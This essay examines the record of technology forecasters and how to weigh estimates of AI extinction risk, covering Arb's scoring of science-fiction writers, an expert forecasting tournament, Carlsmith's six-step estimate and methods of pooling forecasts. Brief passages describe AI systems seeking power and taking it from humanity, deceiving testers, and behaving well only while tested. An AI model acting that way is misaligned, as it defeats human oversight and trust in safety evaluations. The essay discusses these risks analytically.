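Two writers have reviewed the record of futurists and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, wanted to know whether thoughtful people could foresee technology decades ahead. In 2022, when he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, he asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb searched 475 documents, about a third of their non-fiction. The table covers predictions made at least thirty years ahead.

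| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, without the ambiguous | Share right, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky uses the higher percentages. He is most impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. Of the predictions Arb rated difficult, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke 14 and 10, and Heinlein 1 and 16.

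Dan Luu, a programmer, scored futurists far more harshly. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and the most accurate one he could score got 10 per cent of his predictions right. He gave Kurzweil 7 per cent, or 4 correct predictions out of 59.

Luu and Arb reached different verdicts partly because they scored different people. Kurzweil is the only person whose record both discuss. Luu also read each prediction literally and counted a near miss as a miss. He refused to score statements that something "may well" happen or that an existing trend would become more important, and he objects that Arb marked several of these as right. Most of the predictions Arb collected had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions.

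Assessors disagree about how to count the same ratings. Volunteers judged 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. Of all their votes, 12 per cent were "true" and 52 per cent were "false". Luu averages the votes for each prediction, which leaves only 3 of the 105 predictions as "true". It also leaves only 32, or 30 per cent, as "false", because averaging pulls a prediction towards the middle when the volunteers disagree. His correction therefore hurts Kurzweil less than the fall in "true" predictions suggests.

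Some disagreement between scorers is unavoidable even when they use the same rules. Spicer's *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report* used a language model to score an article by Asimov under Arb's system. The model's scores matched Arb's on 7 of the 10 predictions that both had found, and were generally harsher.

Luu is right that near misses should count against a forecaster, so the last column of the table is the fairer one. But his percentages describe people who built careers on bold claims, so they are a poor guide to more careful forecasts. He attributes accurate forecasts to detailed knowledge of a field, but he picked his successful examples, including Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, from memory. Neither man had a baseline. Getting 40 per cent right is impressive if each claim had a one in ten chance of coming true, but poor if each had an even chance. Arb's difficulty ratings partly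 make up for the missing baseline, but the raters were working in 2022, and knowing what happened could easily have influenced them.

### Ranges that were too narrow

Forecasters' central figures were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but their stated ranges were usually too narrow. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind their 100 innovations. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 to come true, twice as many as did. He supports this reading with their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. They would have bet on these at odds that imply chances of 17 to 83 per cent, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were likelier than that. Even on a more generous reading, he finds them overconfident.

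Most people are overconfident about hard questions. Muehlhauser cites a review of experiments in which untrained people who said they were 90 per cent sure were right 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Kahn and Wiener did much worse.

Scientists with detailed models also set their ranges too narrow, as the US Academy did for ozone loss in 1979. Craig and colleagues argue that energy forecasters underestimated the importance of surprises their models did not include. Collecting more forecasts does not reveal such surprises if the forecasters share the same assumptions.

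Forecasts with wider ranges proved more accurate. Farmer and Lafond based their ranges on the errors in thousands of earlier forecasts, and the IPCC's current best estimate of climate sensitivity is at the centre of Charney's 1979 range.

An uncertainty range based on past forecast errors needs many of them. Landsberg's energy forecast was accurate for 1980, but a range based on that success alone would have been far too narrow for 2000.

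### What a forecaster could have known in advance

Some of these explanations were available before the outcomes were known. Demographers in 1958 could see that many of the people alive in 2000 had already been born. The Atomic Energy Commission could have seen that almost none of the reactors in its forecast existed yet. Hansen's group could see that governments had just agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons. A forecaster can also check whether a few people could overturn an assumption, and whether errors in the parts of a total are likely to be correlated.

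Extending a trend until it reaches an impossible value also takes only a few minutes, and Starr could have done this for electricity. This check shows that growth has to slow but not when, which is what the IEA got wrong about solar power.

Compensating errors are much harder to spot in advance. Nobody in 1970 could have known from Mitchell's temperature forecast that his two omissions would nearly cancel, and Hubbert had no reason to think that a better estimate of the amount of oil would make his predicted date less accurate. Forecasters can reduce the risk of missing such errors by publishing the parts of a forecast as well as the total, so that others can check each part as data become available. For example, the UN's overestimate of death rates was visible long before 2000.

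A forecaster cannot confirm that a list of mechanisms is complete. The most useful warning sign that one is missing is a prediction that keeps changing as the data improve, as the Livermore group's estimate of ozone loss did for ten years. The missing polar chemistry did not cause those swings, but they showed how poorly scientists understood the stratosphere, which was reason enough to widen the forecast range before anyone knew what was missing.

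## How much weight to give forecasts of AI risk

Forecasts of AI risk concern an event that has never happened, whereas most of the forecasts in the earlier sections concerned things people had measured for years, such as temperature or population. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", according to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*. He also said that "the risk from present models is low" and that he was worried about AI using its abilities to build smarter AI, according to Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*.

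Other well-known people have given similar figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists 10 to 20 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and up to 20 per cent from Elon Musk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk*, a web page that collects such estimates, reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 14.4 per cent from the 2023 survey of researchers by Grace and colleagues. The page lists this survey twice under different names, so the same opinions appear to come from two surveys.

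These figures describe different events. The survey question covered extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human power, while Amodei's phrase could include disasters that most people survive. The deadlines range from ten years to a hundred, and they are sometimes reported inconsistently. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's figure is not based on data, but she also gives his deadline as 2030 instead of 2036. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A person could hold that opinion about policy whether they put the risk at 1 per cent or at 50.

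### The parts of the forecast

A single figure for AI risk combines several forecasts. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk by 2070 in six steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

1. People can build AI systems that plan and act very capably (65 per cent).
2. They have strong incentives to build and use them (80 per cent).
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that look safe but do (40 per cent).
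4. Some systems seek power in ways that cause great damage (65 per cent).
5. They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity (40 per cent).
6. This is a catastrophe for humanity's future (95 per cent).

Multiplying the steps gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or 5 per cent. Small changes in the steps add up to a large change in the result. Raising the first five by ten percentage points and the last to 100 per cent gives 13 per cent, while lowering all six by ten points gives less than 2 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10 per cent.

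The table matches each part of an AI risk forecast with the historical case it most resembles.

| Part | Historical case | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Moore's law | Most of the growth comes from spending, which cannot keep rising at this rate |
| Capabilities | Chess programs | Chess has one clear measure of success, and general ability has none |
| Dates | Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions | AI now helps with AI research, so progress could speed itself up |
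| Behaviour of the systems | Ozone chemistry over the poles | Chlorine behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it |
| Human response | The Montreal Protocol | Governments had 13 years between the first warning and the treaty |
| Harm | Ehrlich's famines | People had seen famines before, but nobody has seen human extinction |

The record supports some confidence in forecasts of computing power over a few years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also counts trends in computing power among the inputs with predictive value. But knowing how much computing power companies will have in 2030 does little to help predict whether their AI systems will obey them.

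The last three parts are much harder to forecast. The ozone modellers missed the reactions that mattered most, and Ehrlich was nearly right about population growth but wrong about the harm it would cause. Past deaths from AI don't help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that extending the trend in these deaths would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to today's technology.

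### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the most elaborate attempt to forecast such risks, a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts assessed threats from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, and then joined groups that mixed the two. They debated 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

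The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the other participants' forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends this method for subjects where the outcome comes too late to reward forecasters for accuracy. The method relies on the assumption that the best way to predict what careful people will say is to look for the right answer.

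The table gives median forecasts, except in the last row, which gives the average probability each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% |
| Four results in AI that later occurred | 9.7% | 24.6% |

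Extinction here meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. Many participants doubted that AI would have any reason to hunt down people on remote islands. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent for the next decade implies at least as high a probability for the period to 2100, which is more than 26 times the superforecasters' median.

The two groups hardly changed each other's minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because nobody could check their long-range forecasts for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

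The experts were not a typical sample of their fields. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* note that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a leading danger, so this probably raised the experts' median. The superforecasters' median may be out of date, since the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

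Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters who replied put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent, compared with 0.225 per cent for extinction from AI without it. The AI experts' estimate rose from 2 to 6 per cent, still six times the superforecasters' figure, so most of the disagreement must concern what the systems would do, how people would respond and how much harm would follow.

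In a later study, researchers brought together a group of sceptics and a group of people concerned about AI. The sceptics put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 25 per cent. Their estimates were much closer when they considered whether AI would do severe harm, such as a major fall in population or widespread misery, over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave this a 30 per cent chance and the concerned group 40 per cent. The two groups seem to disagree much more about extreme harm this century than about whether AI will ever do great damage.

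### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, counting each part of a question separately. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but the typical participant did no better than assuming no change or simply extending the trend.

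Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI. They had forecast AI's scores on three tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the date when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that result a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent.

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected machines to remove 0.6 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, the experts expected more from their own technology than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate.

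The institute found no significant correlation between how accurately people answered the short-range questions and how likely they thought a long-term catastrophe was. This is only weak evidence that high and low estimates of the risk deserve equal weight, because the 38 questions covered subjects such as test scores, nuclear weapons and the price of hydrogen. None of these subjects shows whether people could keep control of a system more capable than themselves.

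### The case for ignoring the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on estimates of extinction risk from AI at all. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no group of past events resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid without having seen one hit, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI would escape human control.

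That leaves the forecaster's personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a good record on other subjects can't justify trusting it, partly because exaggerated estimates of rare events barely affect a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, a common scoring rule would need about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better.

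This result depends on the mix of questions. A tournament could instead include questions about 1,000 unrelated events, each with a one in a million chance of happening. The second forecaster would expect about ten to happen, but almost certainly none would. This would not answer the larger objection, because someone who correctly dismisses a thousand unlikely disasters could still be wrong about AI.

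Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people often enter AI research believing it will change the world, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict what others do. This is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk.

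Forecasters have also badly underestimated some developments, such as the ozone hole and recent progress in AI. If estimates of AI risk are as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor say, the true risk could be much higher or much lower than estimated.

A government that ignores the forecasts is still relying on a probability. Suppose a safety rule would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth, and the same money spent on health care would save 10 million lives. With 8.2 billion people alive and a risk of p, the rule saves an expected

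0.1 × p × 8.2 billion = 820 million × p

lives. This is more than 10 million if p is above 1.2 per cent. A government that accepts these figures and still chooses health care is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if it has never named a number.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1 per cent chance, within a decade, of technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify precautions. That is right for cheap precautions, such as research, but the same reasoning could justify almost any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this danger to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite reward should decide what a person does.

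Narayanan and Kapoor favour government policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader commented on their essay that this claim requires the same kind of confidence they say others cannot justify.

Another option is to keep the numbers but also report how much the forecaster doesn't know. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. That person might put the chance of rolling a star at a third, based on the visible sides, but anywhere from one to four of the six sides could have stars. Similarly, a forecast of 25 per cent could come from someone who knows a great deal about the risk or from someone who knows almost nothing.

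Lohn therefore suggests that officials also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The answers would show where two experts disagree, but they would still be guesses. An official deciding whether to pay for a precaution would still need a way to combine the answers.

### Combining two forecasts

Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 and another gives 0.4 per cent, close to the superforecasters' median. An official trusts the second forecaster more, and gives the first a weight of 0.2 and the second a weight of 0.8. Averaging the probabilities gives

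0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.4% = 2.3%

The official could instead average the logarithms of the odds. A probability of 10 per cent means odds of 9 to 1 against, and 0.4 per cent means 249 to 1 against. The weighted average of the logarithms corresponds to odds of

9^0.2 × 249^0.8 ≈ 128 to 1 against

or about 0.8 per cent. The two methods therefore give results that differ by a factor of three, from the same forecasts and the same weights.

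| Weight on the 10% forecast | Average of probabilities | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 8.1% | 5.4% |

The difference could change a decision. The safety rule in the earlier example is worth its cost if the risk is above 1.2 per cent, so the official would adopt it after averaging the probabilities but reject it after averaging the log odds. If the money would save only 1 million lives elsewhere, the official would adopt the rule under either method.

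Averaging probabilities gives more influence to the alarmed forecaster, while averaging log odds gives more to the confident sceptic. If the second forecaster lowers the estimate from 0.4 per cent to 0.0004 per cent, the average of the probabilities falls only to 2.0 per cent, but the average of the log odds drops to 0.003 per cent. If the first forecaster instead raises the estimate from 10 to 50 per cent, the average of the probabilities rises to 10.3 per cent and the average of the log odds to only 1.2 per cent.

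Averaging probabilities is correct if the official thinks that one of the two forecasters has the right figure, with a 0.2 chance that it is the first. Averaging log odds makes more sense if both are making rough estimates from the same evidence and tend to be off by a multiple rather than a fixed amount. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that ordinary averages mislead when estimates differ by factors of ten or more, and arrives at a risk of about 1.6 per cent. For a warning about extinction, the first case seems closer to the official's situation, because the forecasters disagree about how the world works, not just about a number.

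Neither method suits forecasters who have independent evidence. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15 and 20 per cent confident of a catastrophe. If neither has any evidence against one, combining their evidence gives 32 per cent, higher than either figure. If the remaining 85 and 80 per cent count as evidence against a catastrophe, the result is about 4 per cent, lower than either.

### Why history does not fix the weights

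The weights of 0.2 and 0.8 are invented, and no one can derive measured ones from the historical record. Mullins found that 35 per cent of long-range forecasts succeeded, but this does not mean that a forecast of extinction has a 35 per cent chance of being right. An official who thinks AI risk resembles the ozone hole will give the warning more weight than one who thinks it resembles the famines Ehrlich predicted, and the historical cases can't show which comparison is better.

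Superforecasters' reputation doesn't settle how much weight to give forecasts of AI risk either. They earned it mostly in a project whose forecasts, as Muehlhauser notes, generally extended only one to six months ahead.

The tournament results provide some evidence, but how much depends on whether the four AI results that came true count as independent. The experts had given each of them a probability two to four times as high as the superforecasters had. Suppose the official treats the 10 per cent forecaster as having the experts' record. If the four results count as a single piece of evidence, since the same fast progress produced them all, the weight on that forecaster rises from 0.2 to about 0.4. If they count as four independent pieces, it rises to about 0.94. Treating them as a single piece is much more reasonable, but even a weight of 0.4 may be too high, because someone who was right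 about how fast AI improves could still be wrong about whether it will kill people.

### Warnings that may prevent what they predict

A warning about AI could be self-defeating if it leads companies and governments to prevent the catastrophe. If the catastrophe happens, nobody will be left to score the forecast. Even if nobody acted on the warning, people would learn little from surviving, because a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe leaves a 90 per cent chance of survival. If humanity is still here after the forecast period, the official should reduce the weight on the 10 per cent forecast only from 0.20 to 0.18.

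Forecasters of AI risk would find it harder to simulate a world without precautions than ozone scientists did after the Montreal Protocol. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that companies try to make AI controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions. So it is unclear what "no precautions" would mean.

Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating their conditions in advance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends asking how a forecast would change under different policies. For example, a forecaster might give a 10 per cent risk if companies release new models without outside testing and 4 per cent if the law requires such testing. If governments pass that law, readers should judge the 4 per cent forecast. The difference between the two figures is more useful for policy than either figure alone. The mathematician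 Timothy Gowers says he doesn't know how worried to be, but in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) he calculates that reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million expected lives.

Forecasters should also say what they expect to see before the catastrophe they predict. Someone who warns that AI will escape control, for example, should expect AI systems to try more often to deceive or evade the people testing them. If such attempts become rarer in well-designed tests as models become more capable, the warning loses some support, although a sufficiently capable system might recognise the tests and behave well during them.

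### Forecasts that come due sooner

The tournament's next questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. If he does, that would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress, because they thought it nine times as likely, but if he doesn't, that would be only weak evidence for the superforecasters' view, since both groups expected that outcome. Other questions cover spending on computer research and the share of adults in rich countries who have or want a job.

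Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of this kind, provided the wording matches what people care about. As an example of a mismatch, they cite a question on the forecasting website Metaculus about whether machines will equal human intelligence before 2040. The combined forecast was 96 per cent, but the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to their essay by a Metaculus employee, argues that stating probabilities shows who forecasts AI progress accurately. Accuracy can be checked this way for questions that come due within a few years, but not for extinction itself.

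Most of the questions that can be scored soon concern computing power and capabilities, which forecasters already understand best. Forecasts of the other parts of AI risk would be more useful. For example, Lohn cites evidence that AI models kept up deceptive behaviour 85 per cent of the time, and forecasters could predict the result of repeating that test on next year's models. They could also estimate the probability that a major government will require approval before companies release advanced models by 2028, or that an attack planned with AI's help will kill more than 1,000 people by 2030.

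*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests events that should make governments revise their plans, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Forecasters could give dates and probabilities for these events now. The 2030 results will also show whether people who forecast well over eight years view long-term risk differently from those who forecast badly.
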